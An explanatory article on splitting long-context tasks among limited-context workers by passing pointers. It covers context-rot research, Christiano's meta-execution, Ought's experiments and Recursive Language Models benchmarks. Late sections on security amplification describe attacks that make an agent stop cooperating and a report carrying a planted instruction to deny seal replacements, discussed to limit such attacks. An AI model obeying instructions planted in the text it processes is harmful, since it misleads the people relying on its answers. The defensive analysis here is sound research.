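# Passing context by pointer instead of by copy when work is split among limited-context workers

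## What is lost when workers copy or summarise for each other

Some tasks involve more text than one reader can take in, such as a long book, the source files of a large program, or the records of a whole company. People usually split such a task among several workers and combine what they find. A worker is a person or a single call to a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that handles one piece of the task and can read only a limited amount. A worker's context is everything it can see while it works. For a language model, the context is a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes, and the context window is the maximum length of that string.

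When a task is split, the worker who has the material is often not the worker who needs it. One solution is to pass context by pointer. The sender leaves the material where it is and gives the receiver a short name for it, and the receiver looks up the material only if its part of the task requires it. Programmers have long worked this way, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the technique to groups of people who answer hard questions in short shifts.

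Suppose forty pumping stations have each filed a maintenance report of 1,000 tokens. A manufacturer then recalls one production batch of pump seals, and someone asks which stations fitted seals from that batch. The answer is in three of the reports, each of which mentions the batch number in a line that looked like routine detail when an engineer wrote it. Any worker answering the question also needs 2,000 tokens of instructions on how to read the reports and reply.

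### Why a worker reads only part of the material

Context windows have grown large but are still finite. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, of which input can take up at most 922,000. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for its larger models and 200,000 for others. The forty reports and the instructions total 42,000 tokens, so they would fit in any of these windows. It would take about 920 such reports to reach Astra's input limit.

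A model's accuracy can fall well before its context window is full. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber hid one relevant sentence in texts of increasing length and measured how often 18 models answered the same question correctly. Accuracy fell as the text grew. Adding one sentence that resembled the right one but didn't answer the question lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more. All three researchers work for Chroma, a database company with a commercial interest in short contexts, and the models are now more than a year old.

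Newer models show a similar decline in long searches. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open-weight models with windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on hard research questions. As the transcripts grew, the models more often stopped without an answer, or with a wrong answer they had expressed doubt about in their reasoning, long before the window ran out. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on the BrowseComp benchmark this way, and prompting it to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

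However, the harm may come from competing statements in the context rather than from its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, held the length of the context fixed and changed the filler. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters kept an accuracy of at least 0.96 up to 32,000 tokens. With filler in the same format as the evidence, accuracy dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different value for the item in question, and statements that only looked similar did much less harm. The study used tiny models on one synthetic task, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. If the pattern does, the 37 irrelevant reports should do little harm unless one of them, such as an uncorrected earlier version, gives a different batch number for one of the three stations.

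The newest models have also narrowed the gap. OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 96.3% on a test of finding one particular item among eight similar ones in 512,000 to 1 million tokens, up from 73.8% for its previous model. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the test covers retrieval, which is easier than reasoning over everything retrieved. Even so, accuracy alone is a weaker argument for short contexts than it was a year ago. Price is still a reason to keep them short, since OpenAI doubles its input rate once a request passes 272,000 tokens.

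Factored cognition, the attempt to solve hard questions through many small, mostly independent tasks, limits each worker's context by design, so a bigger window does not remove the limit. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research non-profit Ought, gives each human worker 15 minutes. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the project for Ought in 2018, explained that the design is meant to keep hidden state from building up in anyone's head and to put every step of the reasoning on record, by having a different person handle each small question and see only what arrives with it. However, a plain-text question can include only limited context. Stuhlmüller's example was a question about why a character in a novel crashed the car, where the novel is too long to put in the question.

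### Copying, summarising and pointing

A worker can pass material to another as a copy, a summary or a pointer. A copy puts the full text into the receiver's context. A summary is a shorter text that the sender writes from the original and the receiver reads instead. A pointer is a short name, such as "report 17", for data kept elsewhere. A worker opens a pointer by replacing it with that data in its own context. It can also forward the pointer unopened, which uses a few tokens however large the data is.

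Copying loses nothing in the transfer, but in the example it fills a worker's context with 40,000 tokens of reports, of which 3,000 matter, and each further worker who receives the reports has to read them again. Summarising greatly reduces that load but can drop details that matter later. If one report is summarised as "seal replaced, pump back in service", the summary omits the batch number, which its writer had no reason to keep before the recall.

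### Why later work cannot repair a summary

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the general point with a standard result from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full material, and *M* a message that someone writes from *C* alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words: no processing of the material can add information about the answer, and any that the message drops is lost to everyone who sees only the message.

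Someone who holds *C* could always write *M* herself and then follow whatever rule the reader of *M* follows, so the best achievable error from *C* is never higher than from *M*. The same reasoning applies at each later step. A second worker who tidies forty summaries into one page, and a third who checks that page for consistency, are both processing *M*, and neither can recover a batch number that *M* lacks. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the message keeps everything that bears on the answer, but a writer who does not know the question has to guess what that is.

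Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, compare sending information before and after the query is known. In their lookup task, one model holds a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. A message written without knowing the query needs on the order of *K* bits to be reliable. If the query comes first, the exchange needs about log₂ *K* bits for the question and one bit for the reply, or 7 bits for 64 entries. With 64 tokens of communication, sending entries without knowing the query gave 74 correct answers out of 100, and asking first gave 100. When both models knew the query from the start, both methods gave 100.

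The advantage disappeared once the table holder packed the entries into a compact code, because a whole table of up to 64 entries then fitted into the allowance. Maintenance reports in prose are unlikely to compress that well without loss. But they contain much that nobody will ask about, and a summariser who anticipates the likely questions can keep more of what matters than the worst case suggests.

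Even a worker who knows the question can send the wrong thing. Suppose that, in the same example, nobody has announced a recall and the question is whether any two stations fitted seals from the same batch. A worker with one report cannot tell, and if each of forty workers sends only its own estimate ("probably not"), the question remains unanswered. Chu and Shen tested this with orders and products, where one model knew the specification and the other knew what had arrived. Combining the models' separate probability estimates gave 44 correct decisions out of 60, while forwarding the specifications to a single reader gave 60 out of 60. The two larger models' estimates were exactly right, so their whole loss came from sending estimates instead of specifications.

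Summarisers also make ordinary mistakes. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave small models a question and had them condense long documents for a larger model that wrote the answer. Of the small models' errors, 36.3% were wrong answers in the summary, 33.3% were summaries with no answer, and 30.4% left out details that the answer needed. Only the last two kinds are losses in the sense of the inequality. A wrong answer is worse in one respect, because it leaves no gap for the reader to notice.

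The inequality assumes that readers make perfect use of whatever they have, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. This matters in practice because a model that uses a long context badly is in effect working from a degraded version of *C*, which may hold no more about the answer than a good summary does. In their experiments on questions that chain several facts together, one model with the full material matched or beat multi-worker designs given the same allowance of reasoning tokens, except at the smallest allowance. On long clinical records, He and colleagues found the opposite. Summaries by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters led to answers 4 percentage points more accurate than those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, working alone.

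Both results make sense if handovers and long contexts each lower the success rate. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) measured the two effects separately on a ledger task with one transaction per step. It then used the measurements to predict when a chain of fresh workers, each starting from its predecessor's summary, should overtake a single worker who keeps everything. The predicted crossover was 10 steps. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The paper tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the crossover itself remains a calculation, and the evidence comes from one task and one model.

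### How a pointer moves the risk

The data-processing argument applies only when the receiver has nothing but the message, so it doesn't cover a worker who can follow a pointer back to *C*. A worker who is given "report 17" in May can open the report in September, after the recall, and find the batch number the engineer recorded.

Some commercial systems now combine the two forms. Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary, when a session regularly nears the limit of its window. OpenAI wrote in the Astra launch post that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding tool, Codex, now has an experimental mode in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows for anything the notes omit. The notes serve as a guide to the original text, and an omitted detail is lost only if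 the model never searches for it.

The batch number survives in storage, but it helps only if some worker opens the right three reports out of forty, and a worker who opens none may look just as busy from the outside. Chu and Shen saw a similar failure in a design that relied on a worker asking for what it needed. In their lookup task, the small model Gemma-4-E4B-it left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the table holder could not tell which entry to send. Asking first had given perfect scores with other models, but here it produced 35 correct answers out of 50, against 37 for sending entries without knowing the query.

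A worker can open the right data and still answer incorrectly. When Chu and Shen gave their 27-billion-parameter model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25. Requesting only the needed entry also gave 25 correct answers, and used 64 tokens of communication instead of up to 256. A worker who opens a pointer to a large object can therefore make the same errors as one who received a copy, which is a reason to store the forty reports behind forty pointers instead of one.

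Opening stored data lazily is easy to confuse with computing an answer lazily. In the first case, a worker fetches existing text only when it needs it, and fetching it later does not change the text. In the second, nobody works on a sub-question until some worker needs the result, so the work is postponed and may turn out to be unnecessary.

### What to measure

Two quantities allow a fair comparison between copying, summarising and pointing. One is the share of needed facts that reach the final answer. The recall example needs three facts, so a system that finds two has a share of two thirds. Its answer will name two stations and leave a recalled seal in a working pump. Because that answer will still read well, whoever runs the test has to know in advance which facts it needs.

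The other is how many calls and tokens the system used. Designs that keep contexts short often gain accuracy by doing extra work. When Xia and colleagues had GLM-4.7 summarise its transcript each time it passed a set length, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, while the average number of tool calls per question rose from 27.7 to 62.8.

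## Making pointers that a worker can pass on unopened

A pointer reduces a worker's reading only if she can pass it on without opening it. Paul Christiano set out rules for this in 2016, in a proposal for building a capable and trustworthy system from many copies of a more limited agent (a person or program that answers questions and follows instructions). In March 2018, Ought published a review of his ideas that included a simple notation for pointers, and then wrote software that let people try them.

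### Messages and four actions

The basic unit in Christiano's scheme is a message, a piece of text that can contain pointers to agents or to other messages. Those other messages can contain pointers too, so a one-line message can be the root of a tree that holds a whole library. Christiano first used such messages in a scheme he called annotated functional programming. In functional programming, a program computes new values and never alters old ones.

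His fuller proposal, meta-execution, gives each worker four actions. She starts with one message and can see that it contains pointers, but not what is behind them. She can look at the message behind a pointer, start a new agent and get back a pointer to it, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or write her own reply, which ends her work and goes to whoever asked her. She can put part of any message she writes in parentheses, and the recipient sees that part only as a pointer.

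Ought uses square brackets for the same purpose and numbers the pointers #1, #2 and so on. The numbers apply only within one workspace, so the same pointer can be #2 for one worker and #1 for the next.

### Forwarding #1 without seeing it

In Ought's example, one worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the worker who picks up the question sees "What is #1 * #2?". To look for a shortcut, she asks "Is #1 equal to 1?", passing on the pointer without opening it. A third worker receives her question, opens the pointer, finds 300 and replies "No".

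The second worker now knows something about the number without having seen it. If the reply had been "Yes", she could have answered with #2 and finished the multiplication without seeing either number. Since it wasn't, she opens #2, finds 5019 and carries on.

With numbers this short she saves nothing, but the steps are the same however much the pointer stands for. In the recall example, the question becomes "Which stations in #1 fitted seals from #2?", where #1 points to the forty reports and #2 to the batch number. The worker who receives it can assign the reading to other workers without doing any herself, and her context holds only her instructions and this one-line question.

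### Reading a book as a linked list

A worker who needs to read the material usually doesn't need all of it at once. Ought stores a book as a linked list, in which each piece ends with a pointer to the next. A worker receives "Summarize the book #1". She opens #1 and finds one sentence, "Who is John Galt?", followed by #2. Opening #2 gives her the next sentence and #3. After opening #3, she has read three sentences and holds #4, a pointer to the rest of the novel.

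Ought's example stops there. To finish, she could ask another worker to summarise #4, include her notes on the opening in the question, and merge the reply with those notes. That worker would read a few more sentences and do the same. Each handover depends on a summary, but the pointers still lead to the original text. If each worker includes #1 in her notes, a later worker who doubts a detail can go back to the beginning and check.

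A linked list is slow to search because a worker has to open every earlier sentence to reach the last one, which takes 8,000 openings in a chain of 8,000 sentences. If the same book is divided into twenty parts of twenty pages, with twenty sentences on a page, a worker can reach any sentence in three openings. Christiano's messages allow either arrangement, since a message can hold any number of pointers. Pointers can also be less obvious than numbers in a text. Ought notes that a page with arrows to the previous and next pages is a pointer system too.

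### Returning something long

Replies are messages too, so they can contain pointers. Otherwise, a worker could receive a book-length text but not return one. Stuhlmüller's example was a request for an essay on architecture that would be too long for any one worker to send back as plain text.

Suppose the worker with the recall question opens #1 and finds a list whose first report is #3 and whose remaining reports are #4. She asks "Did the station in #3 fit seals from #2?" and separately "Which stations in #4 fitted seals from #2?". The second question has the same form as the one she received, so the next worker can treat the remaining 39 reports the same way. If the first reply is "Yes" and the second arrives as #5, she answers with "the list with first element [the station in #3] and remaining elements #5". She hasn't opened #5, and her reply would be just as short if the list had thousands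 of stations. Each worker who reads a report reads only one, which comes to 3,000 tokens with the instructions instead of 42,000.

A person outside the system eventually needs the answer as ordinary text. A program can often produce it by replacing each pointer with what it stands for. But a reply may describe a text without containing it ("the same list in alphabetical order"). For such replies, Christiano proposed that the system ask an agent for the first character of the answer, then for the rest of the string, and repeat the process on the rest. If a character is unclear, the system can ask for its numeric code and then whether that number is zero, even or odd, until every question has a yes-or-no answer.

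### Why nobody may change a message

In both versions of the scheme, messages are immutable, so no worker can alter one once it is written. A worker who sorts a list gets a new message with the sorted version, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. The new message can point to unchanged parts of the old one instead of copying them.

Ought favours immutability because it makes a worker's duty easy to state: she should return whatever will be most helpful to the agent who started her. If she could also overwrite shared material, she would affect workers she has never heard of. For example, if a worker asked to shorten report 17 replaces the original, she helps the person who asked her, but anyone who opens the same pointer in September finds the short version, without the batch number. Pointers protect details from careless summarising only if the text they point to stays the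 same.

Christiano made a related argument about instructions. Programs that change stored data rely on agreements about which parts may change and when, and these agreements differ between programs. Workers in a general-purpose system would need to know a universal version of them from the start. If stored data never changes, workers only have to judge whether a reply is accurate and helpful. He granted that many other designs look equally good at first sight and asked readers to tell him about any that seemed as natural.

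Agents are immutable as well. In Ought's notation, starting an agent returns @1, and asking it about the size of a football field returns an answer and @2, which is the agent after that exchange. A worker can send a follow-up to @2 and get @3, then later return to @2 and ask it something else. The worker can also refer to agents in a message, such as one asking @1 to have @2 and @3 debate question #1. Software can support this by keeping a copy of each state. Nobody can copy a person's state of mind, so Ought would give each follow-up to a different person, who knows only what the earlier workspace contains.

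Because a pointer's contents never change, they can become outdated. If the engineer at station 17 files a correction, everyone with the old pointer still reads the old report, and someone has to ask the question again with a new pointer. Conversations with a user have the same problem, because each message changes the situation for the next. Ought considered two solutions. One is a special pointer, written &1, that nobody can copy and that works only once, so two workers cannot talk to the user at the same time. The other is to put the transcript so far behind an ordinary pointer, ask what to say next, and run the whole computation again after each turn.

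### What universality leaves open

Ought claims that workers who can ask sub-questions and pass pointers are computationally universal, meaning that together they can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough workers and storage. It sketched two proofs. In one, the workers act as an interpreter for the programming language Scheme, following a well-known textbook design. In the other, they simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape one cell at a time.

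For the second, Ought suggests storing the tape so that a worker can move along it in both directions. With immutable messages, the simplest way is to keep two lists, one for the cells to the left of the current position and one for those to the right. A worker receives a message such as "The machine is in state A and reads 0; the cells to its left are #1 and those to its right are #2". The machine's rule for this case might be to write 1, move right and switch to state B. The worker opens #2 and finds that the next cell contains 0 and the rest are #3. She then sends the next worker "The machine is in state B and reads 0; the cells to its left are [1, followed by #1] and those to its right are #3". The size of her context doesn't depend on the length of the tape.

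Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested the claim in late 2018. Ought reported that he used its software Affable to answer questions of the form "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made up only of functions. When a person answers a question without opening a pointer, Affable reuses that answer whatever the pointer leads to the next time. After Elkins worked through two small expressions by hand, Affable could evaluate every later expression automatically. He checked this by reading the learned rules as program code.

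But Elkins already knew the algorithm, a standard one from computer science. Universality guarantees that a group of workers can follow any program they are given, but not that workers with fifteen minutes each can find the right program for a question nobody has solved. Stuhlmüller made this point in 2018, saying that if the workers failed at a task, it would be because they couldn't come up with the program by combining short tasks.

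One case that worried him was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks learning and practicing the concepts from earlier chapters. A worker who opens a pointer to chapter six gets the text but not the practice, and it is unclear how much of that practice others can write down for her.

### Hiding content as a protection

Christiano had another reason to keep workers from seeing everything. Some texts may mislead whoever reads them, and adding readers does not help if the same text misleads them all. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, and asks whether a group can be harder to attack than any of its members.

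Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which the system puts the input behind pointers and asks a group of workers what an agent should do on receiving it, instead of showing one worker the input and asking her to respond. His example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The workers would receive the sentence as a pointer to a list of words, and for each word they could consult an agent that had seen only that word. They might work out what the sentence means without any of them reading the phrase. Donovan, a reader on LessWrong, asked whether this extra step mainly provides security, while the messages and sub-questions provide the capability. That fits what Christiano wrote about it.

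The argument depends on a measure of how complex a question is. Let *µ*(*Q*) be the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would pick *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

so a rarer question counts as more complex. Suppose the simplest attack on one worker has complexity *k*ᴬ, and that workers can split every question of that complexity or more into simpler ones until only safe questions remain. Then no worker ever sees an attack, and an attacker would need something more complex than *k*ᴬ to mislead the group. Repeating the process, with groups in place of individual workers, should raise the bar again.

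Splitting makes a question simpler only if the pieces are less specific than the whole. Christiano assumes that half of the time, the person who picks at random does so by inventing a question and then choosing one of its *N* sub-questions. A sub-question *Q*′ that could come from several parent questions *Q*ᵢ therefore has

*µ*(*Q*′) > Σ *µ*(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

If the actual parent accounts for at most 1/(2*N*) of that sum, the sub-question is more probable than its parent and so less complex. With *N* = 16 sub-questions the limit is 1/32, so each one must leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. Pointers are a natural way to do this. "When did #1 happen?" could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the effects of the Spanish flu, and the worker who answers it can't tell which.

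Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition of complexity and he expected to find a better one. A more practical difficulty is how small a safe question has to be. He would feel fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 100 million random questions, and quite unsafe relying on there being none among 10³⁰. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million a year, so they would need 50 years to reach 100 million. He hoped to speed this up by generating many questions at a time and concentrating on suspicious ones, which he guessed would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often.

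William Saunders calculates in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a set of 100 million inputs corresponds to about 10 words of typical English, and a set of 10³⁰ to about 38. The argument would apply only if nobody read more than a phrase at a time, so it does not protect the worker in the recall example, who opens a report of 1,000 tokens.

Restricting workers this far also takes away some of their abilities. A translator, for example, has knowledge that she can use only when she sees the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that a group of workers who each see a fragment will translate less well, and may end up recommending a dictionary. Saunders points out that if a worker has a finite set of possible inputs, a table listing her response to each one could replace her. Anyone who doubts that a system could do a task by consulting such a table, however often, should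 therefore doubt that these workers could do it. Christiano has some weak evidence for the optimistic view, from three informal rounds of a game. Two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed and backed up their claims with ever simpler ones, until the judge could settle the dispute by checking a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, but the debaters could see the whole picture.

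Splitting a text into words also doesn't deal with bad arguments. At some point a worker has to decide whether a conclusion follows, and a persuasive enough argument might still look sound at every step after it is split up. A group can also be unsafe even if every member is safe. In Christiano's example, a group first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?". Each question is innocent, but together they commit the group to pursuing what may be a mistaken picture of the user's wishes.

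Despite these objections, pointers still limit how many workers read a planted instruction. Suppose one of the forty reports contains an instruction to say that no seals were replaced. If workers pass reports by pointer, only the worker who opens that report reads the instruction, whereas a worker with copies of all forty might apply it to every station. But the worker who reads it may still reply "No", and the final list will then omit a station.

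Nobody appears to have measured even this smaller effect with human workers. Christiano expected it would be hard to tell whether meta-execution improved security at all. He later added that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

### Mosaic, Patchwork and Affable

Ought built three programs around these ideas and released the first two, Mosaic and Patchwork, in 2018. Mosaic, by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, is a web application in which people build trees of questions and answers with pointers. Its first version had no automation and did not assign work to different users. Patchwork, by Ben Weinstein-Raun, runs from the command line and was meant to settle the underlying design. Ought later thought it should perhaps have waited for Patchwork before building Mosaic.

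Ought's *Patchwork* keeps every workspace in a data store, postpones questions until someone needs the answer, and can give a worker a pointer to a whole tree of earlier workspaces to inspect. According to its description, however, this record does not show which pointers a worker opened. Someone checking a wrong answer to the recall question could see every question and reply, but not whether anybody had read report 17.

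Affable, by Elkins, replaced Patchwork in late 2018. It keeps its data in a database that other programs can query, and it exports the steps it has learned from people as readable code.

Mosaic changed most over the same months, under the developer Zak Miller. It began to turn any text in square brackets into a pointer automatically. A scheduler now assigned the work, because Ought had found this harder to do by hand than it expected. Each workspace had limited time, part of which its user could pass on with a sub-question. Mosaic could also limit the number of characters that went into and out of a workspace. Ought also added participants it called oracles, who had full background information and no limits. They answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether the work could be split up.

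### The sessions of late 2018

Before that, only single users had tried Mosaic, informally. In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, with 7 to 10 people in each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research organisation) and similar groups. Together they spent about 50 hours, including time for discussing strategy and giving feedback.

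In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least 1 to 2 hours, roughly twelve times as long. This is elapsed time and does not convert directly into hours of labour, because several people worked at once, often on different questions. Since each session lasted an hour, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted.

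Ought thought the time limit was part of the trouble. Ninety seconds forced people to divide up the work, but it also made them frantic. For later sessions, Ought preferred to limit how much a workspace could read and write, for example to 400 characters. That is about 70 words of English, which is more practical than 10 words but well above the size at which Christiano considered a worker open to attack.

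These sessions cannot show what pointers contributed. Ought reported no comparison group of similar participants who worked on the same questions with the bracketed text in plain view. The slowdown could have come from the time limit, splitting up the questions, inexperience, or the pointers. In earlier internal trials, Ought had asked people not to open too many pointers, but it dropped that rule to make taking part simpler. The texts were also short enough for one person to read and answer within ten minutes, so the participants never handled material too large to copy.

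A second experiment from the same period, called Relay, comes closest to a comparison. Each participant worked for 10 minutes on a shared page and left notes for the next, without having to split the problem into sub-questions. Participants solved four of 40 problems in 281 attempts. These were mathematics and programming puzzles, so the result doesn't show how Relay would do on Mosaic's questions.

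Ought described all of this as exploratory. It was confident that its participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, and it judged dividing up thinking this way to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also doubted that the sessions had reached the difficult part of the problem.

By October 2019 Ought had moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of answers. In these experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two experts' answers. Both experts had read the whole text, but one was honest and the other was trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each became a new contest before a different judge. The experts could not lie about what the text said or where it said it. This use of pointers was different because the experts chose which passages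 the judge would see.

That year Ought also had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answer web questions by splitting them into parts, looking up each part on Google and combining the results. The answers were correct about 30% of the time. By August 2022, Ought described itself as an applied AI lab of ten people and was building Elicit, an AI research assistant whose design relied on supervising the reasoning process instead of its outcomes.

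## Keeping the input in a variable that the model can program over

In Christiano's scheme, the only way to learn anything about a stored text is for a worker to read it. A language model that can write programs can instead run code on the text and read only what the code prints. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025, revised January 2026) builds a general method on this idea. The system stores the user's whole prompt in a program variable and tells the model how to access it. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to further model calls.

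### What happens in a run

At the start, the system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python REPL (read-eval-print loop), a session that runs one piece of code at a time, shows what the code prints, and keeps every variable for the next piece. It also adds a function that sends text to a model and returns the reply. The system then calls the root model, which directs the work, and gives it only the variable's length, its first few characters and an explanation of how to read parts of it.

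The root model replies with code, and the session runs it. The system adds this code to the root model's context, along with a short prefix of the printed output and the output's total length. The root model keeps writing code this way until the code sets a variable called Final. The system returns the value of that variable as the answer.

Because the system trims the output, the root model cannot fill its window by printing the prompt. If each turn can add up to *c* tokens, a window of *K* tokens has room for *K*/*c* turns of that maximum size. With a limit of, say, 2,000 tokens per turn, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for 136 such turns. The code in each turn can call a model any number of times.

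In the recall example, the system would store the forty reports as a list and tell the root model that the list holds 40 texts. The root model could start by searching for the batch number:

```python
hits = [i for i, r in enumerate(reports) if "B-4471" in r]
print(hits)
```

The code prints three positions in the list, and no model has read a report. But this works only if all three engineers wrote the number the same way. If one of them wrote "lot 4471", the search finds two stations and gives no sign of a third. The root model can have other models read the reports instead:

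```python
found = []
for i, r in enumerate(reports):
    reply = ask_model("Did this station fit seals from batch B-4471, "
                      "however the engineer wrote it? Yes or no.\n" + r)
    if reply.lower().startswith("yes"):
        found.append(i)
Final = found
```

This makes forty model calls, and the root model would write the same few lines for forty thousand reports. None of the reports enters the root model's context.

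By default, the models that the code calls have no session of their own. Each receives a copy of its piece of text and replies in text. Only the root model therefore works with pointers, whereas every worker in Christiano's scheme could forward a pointer without opening it. Also unlike Christiano's scheme, the algorithm does not preserve the original reports if the root model assigns a shortened version to the variable that holds them.

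Returning a variable allows very long answers. In one of the paper's runs, the code joined 10,731 pairs of user numbers into a single text, and the root model returned all of them by naming the variable.

### The same tools with the prompt in the window

Zhang and colleagues describe a second algorithm that looks similar but, they argue, can do much less. Its model can also run code, search and call other models, but the prompt goes straight into its context. A prompt longer than the window doesn't fit, and a shorter one leaves less room for the work. The full output of every action also goes into the context, so the system has to compact the context when the window fills up.

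The other two differences concern what the model has to write itself. In the second algorithm, the model has to generate its answer token by token, so the answer has to fit in the window. It also has to write each request to another model as a separate action, because its code cannot make the calls. For the forty reports, that means forty written requests instead of one loop. Zhang and colleagues consider this last difference the most important, because a model can write only a few requests, while a loop can make a call for every line of the prompt or even every pair of lines.

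### Four tasks and two main models

The main experiment compares six set-ups on four tasks. The tasks differ in how much of the input a correct answer depends on.

CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about the source files of a program, and the answer usually depends on a few files. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose answers combine facts from several documents in a collection of 1,000. OOLONG has thousands of short general-knowledge questions, one per line. The model has to classify each one by the kind of answer it calls for (a place, a person, a number and so on) and then count or compare the kinds, so nearly every line matters. OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues wrote, uses the same data but asks for every pair of users whose questions meet some condition.

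The scores are percentages of correct answers on the first two tasks. On OOLONG, a numerical answer that is off by *d* earns 0.75ᵈ. OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1, which falls when the answer includes wrong pairs or leaves out right ones. There were 150 questions for BrowseComp-Plus, 50 for OOLONG and 20 for OOLONG-Pairs.

The two main models were GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls, and Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model. The table gives scores, with the mean cost per question in US dollars in brackets.

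| Model and set-up | CodeQA (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 (0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 (0.14) | 0.1 (0.16) |
| GPT-5, code, prompt in window | 22.0 (0.06) | 51.0 (0.71) | 38.0 (0.61) | 24.7 (0.75) |
| GPT-5, code and sub-calls, prompt in window | 24.0 (0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 (0.85) | 28.4 (1.11) |
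| GPT-5, summaries | 58.0 (1.31) | 70.5 (0.57) | 46.0 (0.13) | 0.1 (0.13) |
| GPT-5, variable, no sub-calls | 58.0 (0.18) | 88.0 (0.44) | 36.0 (0.37) | 43.9 (0.69) |
| GPT-5, variable and sub-calls | 62.0 (0.11) | 91.3 (0.99) | 56.5 (0.43) | 58.0 (0.33) |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 (0.13) | 0.0 | 36.0 (0.06) | 0.1 (0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, code, prompt in window | 24.0 (0.17) | 12.7 (0.39) | 38.0 (1.51) | 0.3 (1.54) |
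| Qwen3-Coder, code and sub-calls, prompt in window | 26.0 (0.28) | 0.0 | 32.0 (1.83) | 0.1 (1.49) |
| Qwen3-Coder, summaries | 50.0 (1.26) | 38.0 (8.98) | 44.1 (0.15) | 0.3 (0.05) |
| Qwen3-Coder, variable, no sub-calls | 66.0 (0.18) | 46.0 (0.82) | 43.5 (0.32) | 17.3 (1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, variable and sub-calls | 56.0 (0.92) | 44.7 (0.84) | 48.0 (0.61) | 23.1 (1.02) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the set-up with code and the prompt in the context window also had a keyword search tool, which is how it could score at all on inputs too large for any window.

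Some of the largest score gaps are weak evidence about the effect of using pointers. GPT-5 on its own scored 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus because 6 million tokens don't fit in its window. Its 24.0 on CodeQA is about what guessing among four options would give, and some of those inputs were also too long for its window.

OOLONG is a fairer test because its 131,000 tokens fit in GPT-5's window. The full method raised GPT-5's score on it from 44.0 to 56.5. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the input is shorter still, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.0. Part of that rise comes from code alone, since a model that has to type out thousands of pairs will rarely finish the list. GPT-5 scored 24.7 when it could use code but still had the whole prompt in its window.

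The advantage depends on input length as well as on the task. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on inputs from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens. The method did consistently better than the base model above about 16,000 tokens and slightly worse on short inputs. On the easiest task, finding one sentence in unrelated text, the base model had little trouble at any length.

### What the variable adds and what the sub-calls add

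Two of the six set-ups separate the effects of the method's parts. One has sub-calls but keeps the prompt in the window, so comparing it with the full method shows the effect of the variable. On the two tasks where the input fits in the window, moving the prompt into a variable raised GPT-5's score from 40.0 to 56.5 on one and from 28.4 to 58.0 on the other. Qwen3-Coder gained 16 and 23 points.

The prompts for the in-window set-ups help explain this. They require the model's code to include all the data it needs, so the model has to copy a list into the code before the code can process it. If the list is in a variable, the model only has to write the variable's name.

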